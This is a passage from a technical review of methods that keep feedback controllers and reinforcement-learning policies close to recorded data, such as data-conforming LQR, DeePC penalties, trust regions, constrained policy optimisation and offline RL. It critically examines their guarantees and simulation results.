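Boundedness is also an easy test for this plant. With no feedback at all, $x_2$ decays by 5% per step and $x_1$ by 2%, and $x_1$ would settle around 6 with a standard deviation of about 5 (own calculation), so it would almost never reach the limit of 50. The percentages therefore measure how often a redesign does damage, but not how well the controllers that stay bounded regulate the plant. Ramadan and colleagues report no achieved costs. They argue that the penalty makes a finite cost more likely, since a loop that diverges has an infinite cost. This fairly answers the concern that a penalised design is suboptimal on paper, but a designer choosing between weights of 20 and 1,000 would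 still want the costs.

### Adding the inputs

The state covariance does not show which inputs were applied in which states. In the first system this hardly matters, because an input has the same effect in every state. Ramadan and colleagues then changed the input coefficient from 0.1 to $0.1 + \tanh(x_1)/9$. When $x_1$ is large and positive, the input acts about twice as strongly as before. Below $x_1 \approx -1.5$, its effect has the opposite sign (own calculation).

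For such systems they compare the joint covariance of state and input. Under $u = Kx + v$, where the probing signal $v$ has variance $V$, the new joint covariance is

$$G_{\text{new}} = \begin{bmatrix} \Sigma & \Sigma K^\top \\ K\Sigma & K\Sigma K^\top + V \end{bmatrix}.$$

The measure of distance starts from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a non-negative number that is zero only if two distributions are equal. For two zero-mean Gaussian distributions of dimension $n$, the number of states plus inputs, it is

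$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{tr}(G_{\text{data}}^{-1}G_{\text{new}}) - n + \ln\frac{\det G_{\text{data}}}{\det G_{\text{new}}}\Big].$$

The logarithm doesn't fit the linear form of a semidefinite program, so they approximate it. It equals the trace of the matrix logarithm of $G_{\text{data}}G_{\text{new}}^{-1}$. If this product is close to the identity matrix $I$, its logarithm is close to the product minus $I$. Dropping constants and the factor one half leaves

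$$F = \mathrm{tr}\big(G_{\text{data}}^{-1}G_{\text{new}} + G_{\text{data}}G_{\text{new}}^{-1}\big).$$

The approximation holds only near the data, but $F$ still has its minimum at $G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{data}}$. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $G_{\text{data}}^{-1}G_{\text{new}}$. With a single variable, the only eigenvalue is the ratio of the new variance to the old. $F$ is the sum of $\lambda_i + 1/\lambda_i$ over all $i$. Each term is at least 2 and equals 2 only at $\lambda_i = 1$, so $F$ reaches its minimum of $2n$ exactly when $G_{\text{new}} = G_{\text{data}}$. $F$ is also convex in $G_{\text{new}}$.

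The approximation $F$ penalizes halving the spread of a variable as much as doubling it, because $F$ is symmetric. Apart from constants, half of $F$ is the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The original divergence is 0.81 for a doubled spread and 0.32 for a halved one (own calculation), which suits the purpose better, since a narrower distribution visits few new states. The designer could keep the original divergence. The determinant of $G_{\text{new}}$ is $\det V \cdot \det\Sigma$, and $-\ln\det\Sigma$ is convex, so solvers that accept logarithms of determinants can handle it.

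To express $F$ through $\Sigma$ and $L$, Ramadan and colleagues introduce three more auxiliary matrices and replace $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{data}}\Sigma^{-1}$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$, which again assumes that the new covariance is close to the old. The cost becomes

$$\mathrm{tr}(Q\Sigma)+\mathrm{tr}(RZ_0)+\gamma\big\{\mathrm{tr}(G_{\text{data}}^{-1}Z_1)+\mathrm{tr}(V^{-1}Z_2)+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{data}}Z_3)\big\}.$$

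$Z_1$ bounds $G_{\text{new}}$ from above and $Z_3$ bounds $\Sigma^{-1}$. $Z_2$ bounds $(K-\hat K)\Sigma(K-\hat K)^\top$, where $\hat K$ is the gain from a least-squares fit of the recorded inputs to the recorded states. This gain is an estimate of the initial gain, and the term penalises any departure from it.

For the unpenalised redesign in the table above, $F$ exceeds its minimum by 66.6, and 63.6 of that comes from the change in gain rather than the change in the spread of the states (own calculation). The joint version is therefore largely another way of taking small steps in gain. It measures each step by how much the input changes in the states that occur, relative to the probing signal. With a weaker probing signal, the same step increases $F$ more, because the data contain less evidence about inputs the old controller would not have chosen.

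The results for the state-dependent input effect, again from 1,000 repetitions that began with a bounded experiment, were:

| Design | Gain | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $[-0.63, -1.73]$ | 15.1% |
| State penalty, $\gamma' = 20$ | $[-0.17, -1.16]$ | 45.5% |
| State penalty, $\gamma' = 1{,}000$ | $[-0.17, -1.15]$ | 43.9% |
| Joint penalty, $\gamma = 10$ | $[-0.19, -8.5]$ | 99.7% |

Raising the weight of the state penalty fiftyfold had no effect because the relaxed Lyapunov condition is an inequality. It requires only that $\Sigma$ be at least as large as the steady-state covariance under the new gain. The optimisation can therefore make the penalty zero at any weight by setting $\Sigma$ equal to $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$, even when the gain produces a smaller covariance. It then uses the remaining freedom to reduce input. Ramadan and colleagues report that the inequality was mostly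 slack in this example and almost never slack in the first.

For the identified linear model, a slack inequality is harmless, as the paper argues, because the actual spread is then smaller than the designed one and the controller is more conservative than intended. But more than half of the runs with the state penalty failed, and in those runs the real system left the region where the model holds. The paper proves where $F$ has its minimum and how the optimisation behaves for the fitted model, but no theorem covers the real nonlinear system. The evidence that real states stay near the data comes from simulation.

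The joint penalty's 99.7% is probably due mostly to the initial controller, since both entries of the new gain differ by only about 5% from the initial $[-0.2, -9.0]$. Ramadan and colleagues point out this small change and reply that the initial controller is fixed, perhaps even a human operator under strict test conditions, while the new design depends on a weight that the engineer can lower later. This describes the method correctly but doesn't make the 99.7% evidence of safe improvement. Running 2,000 further steps under the initial gain would settle the question, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

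The method also needs data that some linear model fits well and that look roughly Gaussian, since two distributions with the same covariance can differ in how often they produce large excursions. Ramadan and colleagues note that if these assumptions fail badly, the designer has to fit a nonlinear model and solve a non-convex problem, losing the method's main practical advantage. Under these assumptions, the joint design for a two-state system took six milliseconds on a laptop. They estimate that the computation grows with the cube of the number of states, as for ordinary LQR, and that the method scales to hundreds of states. That seems optimistic for general-purpose solvers, since $\Sigma$ alone has about $n_x^2/2$ unknown entries for $n_x$ states, and solving for that many unknowns without exploiting their structure takes computation that grows closer to the sixth power of $n_x$.

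### Lowering the weight

Ramadan and colleagues intend the penalty as the first stage of a longer procedure. The engineer starts with a high penalty weight to keep the first redesign close to the data. If the new data show nothing alarming, the engineer refits the model, lowers the weight and redesigns. Each round allows a somewhat larger shift and supplies data from the newly visited region.

A similar procedure moves the operating point. The engineer solves for the gain and the covariance, then computes a new mean state and input that lower the cost while staying close to the recorded mean, and repeats both steps. For plants that must follow a reference, the advice is to begin with slow, gentle references, because a reference can lead the system into unrecorded states even if the controller is cautious.

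None of the reported simulations uses this schedule. Each uses a controller designed once from one batch of data, with a fixed weight. How fast to lower the weight and what should count as alarming remain matters of judgement.

If, in the second round on the two-state system, the engineer runs the gain printed for weight 20 for 2,000 steps and refits the linear model, the omitted quadratic term changes the fitted coefficient of $x_2$ by about 0.015. That is only half the coefficient's standard error, so the new model would look like the old one and the engineer would have no reason to stop. But if the engineer adds a term in $x_2^2$ to the fit, the standard error of its coefficient is now about 0.04 rather than 0.18, small enough to detect the true value of 0.11 (own calculations). A cautious first step can therefore reveal the nonlinearity while the loop is still far from its runaway threshold,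 provided that the engineer looks for it. Refitting only linear models and lowering the weight on schedule would probably lead back to the unstable design.

*Tackling performativity in discrete-time dynamical systems* studies a related loop for systems whose noise depends on the input. Its method alternates between estimating a confidence set for the noise under the current input sequence and designing a new sequence for the worst noise in that set. Under regularity conditions, the iteration converges to a near-optimal sequence. This supports the idea of redesigning in rounds, but the method plans its inputs in advance without feedback and does not penalise large shifts.

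Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, studies neural networks that are trained offline and then connected to the plant, where their own actions shift the states away from the training distribution. In simulations of a Duffing oscillator, a vibrating system with a nonlinear spring, fixed networks failed, while slow online learning within bounds kept the trajectories from diverging. This approach lets the shift happen and corrects the controller afterwards, so it works only if the plant can tolerate the delay.

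### Staying near the data in predictive control

LQR cannot impose a hard limit on a state or input, but model predictive control (MPC) can. At every step, MPC plans a sequence of inputs over a short horizon within the limits, applies only the first input, measures the result and plans again. Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu (2025) extend the penalty to MPC in *Floodgates up to contain the DeePC and limit extrapolation*.

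Since MPC plans individual points rather than a steady-state distribution, they penalise each planned point by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the data,

$$d^2 = (z-\mu)^\top G_{\text{data}}^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

where $z$ combines the planned state and input and $\mu$ is the mean of the data. With one variable, $d$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also takes account of how the variables move together, so a state and an input that are each ordinary can still form an outlier as a pair. If the data are Gaussian, $d^2$ follows a chi-square distribution. For two states and one input, 95% of the recorded points should lie below $d^2 = 7.8$. The engineer can use such a threshold to leave ordinary points unpenalised and charge only for the excess beyond it. A very high threshold would switch the penalty off.

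The same paper applies the penalty to data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which plans without fitting a model first. Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler introduced DeePC in *Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2018). The method cuts the recorded data into overlapping segments, each with a short past and a longer future, and makes them the columns of a matrix. For a linear system without noise, and with sufficiently varied inputs, every possible trajectory is a weighted sum of these columns. The controller looks for weights that reproduce the latest measurements in the past part and minimize the control objective over the future part while satisfying the constraints. Coulson and colleagues proved that, for such a system, DeePC applies the same inputs as MPC with an exact model.

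On a nonlinear system, the weighted sums are only approximations. *From Shadow to Light* (2025) states that DeePC can handle mild nonlinearity, but that strongly nonlinear systems require the controller to keep replacing its recorded data during operation. Ramadan and colleagues add that engineers easily forget the method assumes linearity when there is no explicit model.

DeePC doesn't measure the full state, so the penalty applies to short windows of inputs and outputs used in place of the state. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance of these windows makes it invertible. The planning problem remains a quadratic program and is about as easy to solve as without the penalty.

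Their test uses the system with the state-dependent input effect, but with less noise, and the controller measures only $x_2$. They recorded 200 samples under the feedback $u = -6y$, where $y$ is the noisy measurement. Each segment covered four past steps and eight future steps. Ordinary DeePC drove $|y|$ beyond 50 within 100 steps in all 100 repetitions. With a penalty weight of 5, this happened in 2% of runs.

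Ordinary DeePC may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison for a reason that has little to do with nonlinearity. As the paper describes the experiment, the recorded input is exactly $-6$ times the recorded output at every step, because the measurement noise enters both and there is no separate probing signal. Every segment of the data, and every weighted sum of segments, therefore follows the same rule. Such data don't show how the system would respond to a different input, and they would mislead ordinary DeePC even on a linear plant. A run on the linear part of the system would separate the two causes, but Ramadan and colleagues don't report one. The first simulations, which added an independent probing signal to the input, are better evidence for the penalty.

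### Robust and gain-scheduled designs

A robust design loses its guarantee if the new gain moves the plant to states where the design's set of models no longer applies. *Dampening parameter distributional shifts under robust control and gain scheduling* (Ramadan and Anitescu, 2024) demonstrates this on an example and proposes a remedy.

They start from a list of models $(A_i, B_i)$. An engineer can infer the list from data or, if the nonlinear equations are available, compute local linear approximations at a grid of points, as in gain scheduling, where controllers rely on different local models in different parts of the operating range. The set consists of all weighted averages of the listed models, their convex hull. The design requires a single covariance $\Sigma$ that satisfies the Lyapunov inequality for every listed model at once:

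$$\Sigma \succeq (A_i+B_iK)\,\Sigma\,(A_i+B_iK)^\top + B_iVB_i^\top + W \quad \text{for all } i.$$

This condition, called quadratic stability, covers every model in the hull. The data-conforming version adds the joint penalty to the cost without changing the constraints, so it has a solution whenever the ordinary robust problem has one. Ramadan and Anitescu also prove that the designed $\Sigma$ is an upper bound on the steady-state covariance under each listed model. Keeping $\Sigma$ close to the data therefore limits the spread under all of these models.

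The example makes both nonlinear terms more than twice as strong, with 0.25 in place of 1/9. In the local approximation at a point, the effect of $x_2$ on $x_1$ is $0.1 + 0.5x_2$. It therefore changes sign at $x_2 = -0.2$, and a wider spread of $x_2$ directly means a wider set of models. Each repetition drew 500 grid points from a Gaussian distribution with variance 0.5 in both states and in the input, and computed the local models and their hull, which in one case had 39 corners. It then designed three gains and ran each for 500 steps. Over 1,000 repetitions, the shares of runs in which both states stayed below 100 in magnitude were:

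| Design | Stable runs |
|---|---|
| LQR for the model at the origin | 0.0% |
| Robust LQR | 64.9% |
| Data-conforming robust LQR, $\gamma = 10$ | 94.8% |

The robust design failed in a third of the runs. Plots of the local models along its trajectories show that the models left the region covered by the grid, and therefore by the stability proof.

The improvement to 94.8% is harder to interpret. No controller had run on this plant before the design, so the data were points the designers chose, with states and inputs independent of each other. A least-squares fit of input to state would give a gain near zero, and the joint penalty pulls the new gain towards that value. With the probing variance of 0.05 and the weight of 10, this raises the penalty on feedback by a factor of about 200 (own calculation). This plant, too, should stay well below the limit of 100 without feedback, so the penalised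 design may have stayed below it mostly because it acts more gently. In a plant that is unstable without control, a pull towards zero gain would be dangerous, and the designer would need data from a working controller instead.

### Rejecting controllers and selecting data

Two other families of methods compare a controller with past data but don't restrict where the system goes next. Unfalsified control, the idea behind the test that Kosut used on stored records, gives a yes-or-no result for each candidate controller. Ramadan and colleagues prefer a distance between distributions because it measures degrees of difference and handles random disturbances, where a single unlucky sample could change a yes-or-no result.

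Unfalsification also can't detect a danger in a region that the old data never reached. In the two-state system, the first record gives little reason to reject the redesign that later diverges. The data-conforming penalty is large for that redesign because the redesign would spread $x_2$ more widely, and computing the penalty requires no information about the quadratic term. However, the penalty also discourages harmless shifts.

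A controller can also select the past data closest to its current operation, rather than keep its operation close to all past data. *Choose Wisely* (Näf, Moffat and colleagues, 2025) proposes Select-DPC, a data-driven predictive control method for nonlinear systems that uses only the recorded trajectories most similar to the current one. At each step, the controller ranks all recorded trajectories by their distance from its last planned trajectory and keeps a fixed number of the closest. It plans again using only these and repeats the selection until the plan settles. A smooth nonlinear system is almost linear near a given trajectory, so predicting with weighted sums of nearby trajectories is much more accurate. Distances become less meaningful when trajectories consist of many numbers, so Näf and colleagues also test a selection method that first compresses the trajectories to fewer dimensions.

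In simulations of a rocket landing, a robotic arm and the swing-up of a pendulum on a cart, Select-DPC had lower control costs and better predictions than both ordinary DeePC and a version that uses the most recent data. Some of these tasks require large movements through very different states, which a penalty on distribution shift would obstruct. But Select-DPC needs a large library that already covers those states. If the plan reaches states outside the library, the selection rule still returns the nearest trajectories, however far away they are, and the controller extrapolates from them without warning. The data-conforming penalty addresses this case. The two methods would combine naturally, with selection improving predictions inside the library and the penalty limiting departures from it.

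Closeness isn't always the best criterion for selection either. In *Task-Aware Datamodel-Based Column Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that two equally close sets of trajectories can lead to very different control. They train a neural network to score each recorded trajectory by how much including it lowers the tracking cost, and keep those with the best scores. On a simulated racing car with 1,185 recorded trajectories, Select-DPC was better when the controller could keep only 30 of them. Selecting by the learned scores was clearly better with 60 or 90, and with 90 it also outperformed the controller that used all the data.

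To learn these scores, Li and colleagues ran the controller with randomly chosen subsets of the data and recorded how well it tracked. These trials take only computing time in a simulator, but on a real plant each one would be an experiment with an untested controller.

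## Limiting policy change and expected harm in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning relies on experiments with untested controllers. After each step, a program records the new state and a numerical reward, and it changes its policy to make well-rewarded inputs (called actions in this field) more likely. In state $x$, the policy usually draws the input $u$ at random from a distribution $\pi(u|x)$, and this randomness serves the same purpose as a probing signal. Many reinforcement learning algorithms need no model of the plant, and the policy can be a neural network with thousands of parameters.

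### Bounding each update

Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, limit the same quantity that data-conforming control penalises. They maximise the average reward subject to

$$D_{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, q) \le \epsilon,$$

where $q$ is the state-input distribution in the data and $p_\pi$ is the one that the new policy would produce. The best policy under this limit is proportional to

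$$q(x,u)\,\exp\!\big(\Delta(x,u)/\eta\big).$$

$\Delta$ is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated value of the present one. It is positive if the input turns out better than expected. The limit $\epsilon$ determines $\eta$. A stricter limit gives a larger $\eta$ and keeps the new policy closer to the data. Suppose the data contain two inputs equally often in some state, and their $\Delta$ values differ by 1. The new policy chooses the better one 73% of the time at $\eta = 1$ and almost always at $\eta = 0.1$. If an input never occurs in the data for that state, $q$ is zero, so the new policy never applies it there.

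Peters and colleagues limited policy changes to prevent a bias in learning and to stop the policy from settling too early on whatever had worked so far, not for physical safety. The bias arises because a policy chosen purely for its recorded return tends to avoid states where the data happen to contain only bad inputs, even if good ones exist. Peters and colleagues leave the choice of $\epsilon$ to the user and warn that an excessively large value can destroy the policy. In a simulated table-tennis task, where the policy chose among prepared strokes, learning from an initial success rate of about 24% stalled at about 39%. With a better initial policy, it reached up to 59%. The limit keeps each update near the data, but the outcome still depends heavily on the controller that collected them.

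To compute $p_\pi$, the algorithm has to work out which states the new policy will visit. Trust region policy optimisation, which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, avoids this by comparing only the inputs that the old and new policies would choose in the states already visited. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the update as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{old},\,u\sim\pi}\big[A(x,u)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{old}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|x))\big] \le \delta.$$

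The advantage $A(x,u)$ is how much more total reward the system earns by applying $u$ once and then following the old policy than by following the old policy throughout. The algorithm can estimate both expressions from trials of the old policy, even if the policy is a large neural network. For small updates, the first expression predicts the true change in performance, up to a constant factor.

A trust region measures distribution shift only indirectly. The divergence between two state-input distributions splits into two parts: the divergence between the state distributions, and the divergence between the chosen inputs, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. The trust region omits the first part and averages the second over the states that the old policy visits.

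This makes a large difference in the two-state system with the omitted term $x_2^2/9$. For the redesign from the gain $[-0.2, -9.0]$ to $[-0.50, -2.03]$, with the probing signal treated as the policy's randomness, the trust region measures a change of 6.9 on the linear part of the system. The full divergence, which relative entropy policy search limits, is 25.8 (own calculations). It is larger because the two controllers' inputs differ most when $x_2$ is large, and the new controller makes $x_2$ large more often.

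With a limit of 0.01, either measure would forbid this redesign as a single step. A trust region of that size would still let the policy move in a straight line between the two gains in about 34 updates (own calculation), because the limit applies only to the change from the latest policy. The algorithm has one protection that certainty equivalence lacks. It estimates every update from rewards recorded on the real plant, so the quadratic term affects those estimates as soon as it affects the visited states. However, a runaway that happens once in many thousands of steps could still be missing from every batch.

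### Refitting local models after every batch

Guided policy search combines a limit on policy change with fitted linear models. Levine and Abbeel (2014), in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, apply it to tasks that consist of short episodes. At each time step $t$ the controller is linear with its own gain, $u_t = K_t x_t + k_t$ plus noise. One round of learning runs as follows:

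1. Run the present controller several times from similar starting states.
2. For each time step, fit a linear model of the next state to the recorded trials.
3. Working backwards from the last step, compute the controller that minimises the predicted cost, subject to a limit $\epsilon$ on the KL divergence between the new and old distributions of whole trajectories.
4. Run the new controller and compare the actual improvement with the predicted one. The algorithm can then adjust $\epsilon$ and repeat the cycle.

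Like the data-conforming penalty, the limit is needed because the fitted models hold only near the recorded trials. Levine and Abbeel warn that without it the system quickly falls into unstable, high-cost parts of the state space, and both *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation* (2016) and *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) justify the limit the same way. Robotics researchers were limiting distribution shift for this reason about ten years before Ramadan and colleagues proposed data-conforming control.

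The mathematics is also close. The probability of a trajectory is a product of input probabilities, which depend on the controller, and next-state probabilities, which depend on the plant. The old and new controllers act on the same plant, so the next-state probabilities cancel in the divergence. As *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives, what remains is the sum over time of the divergence between the chosen inputs, averaged over the states that the new controller visits. For a single input with fixed noise variance $V$ and zero-mean states, each step contributes

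$$\frac{(K_{\text{new}}-K_{\text{old}})\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}\,(K_{\text{new}}-K_{\text{old}})^\top}{2V}.$$

Apart from the factor of one half, this is the term in the joint penalty of Ramadan and colleagues that discourages a departure from the initial gain. For the redesign of the two-state system it equals 24.9 per step (own calculation). To enforce their limit, Levine and Abbeel turn it into a penalty as well. They add the divergence to the cost with a weight and search for the weight at which the divergence meets the limit. Both methods therefore fit a linear model to the latest data, minimise a quadratic cost plus a penalty on distribution shift, run the result and fit again. They differ in the following ways:

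| | Guided policy search | Data-conforming control |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Short episodes from similar starting states | Continuous running in steady state |
| Model | A separate linear model for each time step | One linear model |
| Controller | A sequence of gains, which a neural network later imitates | One fixed gain |
| Point of comparison | The previous controller | The covariance of the recorded data |
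| Strength of the penalty | The algorithm finds the weight that meets a limit | The engineer chooses the weight |

Separate models let the controller follow a large movement through states with very different dynamics, which a single linear model around one operating point can't represent. They can even handle contact between solid objects, where the dynamics change abruptly. There, the fit averages the behaviour on both sides of the contact, in proportion to how often the trials visit each side. But short episodes don't reveal slow instabilities. A loop that would diverge after 1,000 steps looks stable in an episode of 100 steps, and someone resets the system before the next trial. Data-conforming control requires the modelled loop to be stable indefinitely, although the nonlinearity omitted from the model can still make the real loop unstable.

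Comparing predicted and actual improvement in step 4 partly automates a decision that Ramadan and colleagues leave to the engineer, which is how much shift to allow in the next round. It can also expose an error to which both methods are prone, though only after the new controller has run. The divergence depends on the states that the new controller will actually visit, but the algorithm predicts those states with the fitted models. If the state of the real two-state system grows without limit, the true divergence does too, while the predicted value stays at 24.9 per step.

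Levine and Abbeel tested the method in simulation on inserting a peg into a slot, moving a flexible arm with 25 joints, swimming and walking. In the insertion and arm tasks, it needed only a few hundred trials to learn better controllers than the earlier policy-search methods in the comparison. Fitting a rough global model to trials from several rounds reduced the number of trials per round from 20 to 5. On three-dimensional insertion, the method outperformed a standard optimiser that knew the true dynamics, because abrupt contacts disrupt methods that rely on derivatives. These results show that the method learns efficiently but provide little evidence about its safety. For the walking robot, the reported average distance excludes the trials in which it fell.

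The neural network never has to run during training, which Levine and Abbeel count as a safety benefit because a linear controller is easier to stabilise. However, the network learns to match the linear controllers only in the states they visit. Small errors in imitation can take the plant into other states, so the network's first run on it is a new experiment that the limit on the linear controllers doesn't cover.

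### Capping the expected cost

None of these limits distinguishes a harmful state from a harmless one. A constrained Markov decision process does. It gives every step a cost $C$ as well as a reward, and sets a limit $d$ on the expected discounted total

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. A policy is admissible if it respects every limit, and the aim is to find the admissible policy with the most reward.

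Suppose that each step with $|x_2| > 0.9$ in the two-state system incurs a penalty of 1, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A system that breaks the limit at every step has a discounted total of 100, so $J_C$ is roughly the percentage of steps in violation. Setting $d = 1$ therefore amounts to the 1% allowance that the initial controller meets and the certainty-equivalent redesign exceeds. This rules out the redesign even if the engineer doesn't know the quadratic term, as long as they already know that $x_2$ should stay small.

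The limit applies only to an average. It allows a policy that briefly breaks the rule in every episode, but also one that obeys the rule for 99 episodes and breaks it throughout the hundredth. The first policy may be acceptable for a motor that can tolerate short overloads, but the second might destroy the motor.

It is difficult to check whether a new policy respects the limit before running it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that another policy's cost can't be calculated exactly from trials of the current one. Achiam and colleagues therefore estimate the new policy's cost, as they do its reward, by taking the current policy's expected value and adding the predicted change, averaged over the states the current policy visits. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation, maximises predicted reward while keeping the estimated cost below $d$ and the policy within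 a trust region of size $\delta$.

They also prove how wrong the estimate can be. If the present policy respects the limit and the algorithm solves the update exactly, the new policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\, a_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The worst-case cost advantage, $a_C$, is the largest magnitude, over all states, of the average change in future cost when the new policy makes one choice and the old policy makes all later ones. The square root converts a KL divergence into a bound on how often the two policies choose differently. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds up the cost over time, and the other accounts for states gradually drifting away from those in the data.

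With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $a_C = 1$, the permitted excess is

$$\frac{0.1414 \times 0.99}{0.0001} \approx 1{,}400.$$

If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee rules out no possible total. Reducing the excess to 1 by shrinking the trust region would require $\delta \approx 5\times10^{-9}$, and each update would then move the policy only about 1/1,400 as far (own calculations).

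The bound is somewhat better than this example suggests, because $a_C$ also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. But to limit the excess to 1 at $\delta = 0.01$, $a_C$ would have to stay below about 0.0007 in every state, including those that no trial has reached, and recorded data alone can't establish that. The practical algorithm also departs from the theorem by replacing the exact problem with linear and quadratic approximations estimated from samples. The theorem is therefore a reason to keep updates small, but it can't certify that the next experiment is safe. If the policy breaks the limit, the algorithm makes a recovery update that only reduces cost.

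The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in a circle while staying inside a narrower safe region. The point mass and the four-legged robot also had to collect apples without touching bombs. Their algorithm kept the constrained cost close to its limit in all tasks. In most of them, the constrained cost was the true cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

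They compared this algorithm with one that adjusts a penalty weight gradually, raising it when the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. For the four-legged robot, the gradual method roughly respected the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose too fast for the penalty weight to keep up. Fixed penalties did worse on the same task. With a weight of 1 the robot accumulated very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Data-conforming control may also be sensitive to the weight, since the engineer chooses a fixed one, although the right value there depends on a different penalty.

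### Learning without new trials

Offline reinforcement learning avoids dangerous experiments during training because the algorithm must find a good policy from a fixed set of recorded data, without running anything. The algorithm estimates the total reward that each input will lead to. If it simply chooses the input with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose reward it has overestimated. Suppose that ten inputs are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will then be too high by 1.5 on average (own calculation). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the next trial would expose the mistake, but an offline algorithm uses the inflated value to estimate the values of earlier states, and the error spreads.

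Errors are largest where the data are sparse, so offline methods penalise leaving the data. Some penalise divergence from the policy that collected the data. Others, such as conservative Q-learning, lower the estimated value of inputs that the data don't contain. Methods that learn a model of the plant can subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as one of data coverage. A learned policy can select inputs in poorly covered regions even though the plant has not changed.

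Ramadan and colleagues acknowledge that offline learning resembles their own method, but say that it restricts exploration mainly for data efficiency. They also object that its algorithms are complex and require difficult nonlinear optimisation. The more important difference for a plant is that penalising overestimated value doesn't necessarily prevent physical harm.

Suppose pump data were recorded at 40% to 70% of full speed, with a reward for throughput. A learned value function might extrapolate the benefits of higher speed and assign the highest value to 100%. An offline penalty would prevent this, which is good for the estimate and probably for the pump. But suppose vibration at 65% slowly cracks the shaft and the reward doesn't include vibration. The penalty wouldn't discourage running at 65%, because the data contain many examples of it, but it may discourage a shutdown, the one input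 that would protect the pump, because the data contain none.

A policy trained offline must also eventually be tested on the plant. Wibowo and colleagues describe how the new states and inputs can then differ from the recorded ones and make further learning unstable. Offline methods can make this first experiment more cautious, but its result is unknown until the policy runs.

### Violations before the final policy

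Training can be dangerous even when the final results look safe. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods that take safety costs into account on 24 combinations of task and difficulty, using eight simulated tasks at three levels each. It counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. PPOLag, which learns a penalty weight, produced safe final policies in 96% of cases, but it earned the highest reward among safe policies in only two of the 24 combinations. P3O, which raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit, did so in eight, and 71% of its final policies were safe.

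For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far the cost exceeded its limit over the whole of training, at the easiest level. P3O had the highest mean learning efficiency and generally the largest violations. When a humanoid robot had to move forward while obeying a speed limit, all four methods met the cost limit of 25 at the end of training, but three had exceeded it along the way, P3O by an average of more than 25. Only FOCOPS, which limits policy change with a trust region, stayed within the limit throughout, and it barely learned the task. When a point robot had to push a block, or to circle inside a boundary, every method noticeably broke the limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues explain that an agent must discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. This is true of methods that learn about harm only from recorded costs, and it is a serious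 objection to starting them on a real plant.

Two other recent papers also track violations over time. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records the point in training by which 90% of violations had occurred, and finds far fewer in the later stages. This decline is little help if the first serious violation would destroy the plant. In *CAPSULE* (2026), a trust-region method with a learned penalty had the most violations of the methods tested on a one-legged hopping robot. It also accumulated higher rewards because it didn't respect the constraints.

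These measurements probably miss some of the harm. *CAPSULE* counts violations in evaluation episodes after each update, and *CRAX* uses the policy's evaluated cost at successive points in training. Neither directly measures harm in the training episodes, where the policy also tries random inputs. Safety filters, which replace an input when they can't verify a safe continuation, can also act during those episodes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that even approximate filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training.

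### Failing in simulation first

The best argument for these methods is that they work on problems too large and too nonlinear for one linear design. The humanoid in *CRAX* has 17 inputs and 376 observed variables. Treating those variables as the state in data-conforming LQR would give the covariance matrix alone about 71,000 unknown entries (own calculation), and no single linear model would fit a robot that repeatedly strikes the ground. A trust-region method needs only trials, rewards and an adjustable policy.

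This approach needs many trials. Each training run in *CRAX* takes 500 million steps, or about 87 days of continuous movement for the humanoid (own calculation). At its peak speed on the humanoid speed-limit task, the simulator can produce that many steps in about 25 minutes, and a simulated fall damages nothing. Defenders can reasonably say that early violations do no harm if they all happen in simulation. Tomilin and colleagues note that policies trained in simulation have sometimes transferred to physical robots.

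The objection is that a simulator can omit the effects that make a new controller dangerous. Suppose an engineer builds a simulator of the two-state system from the identified linear model and penalises every step with $|x_1| > 9.2$, the limit beyond which the certainty-equivalent redesign runs away on the real system. In the simulator, the initial controller exceeds this limit at about 0.24% of steps and the redesign at 0.012% (own calculation). The redesign therefore looks 20 times safer, although it is the dangerous one on the real system. More simulated trials would estimate these rates more precisely without correcting the ranking, and a constrained algorithm would correctly classify the redesign as meeting the limit in the simulator.

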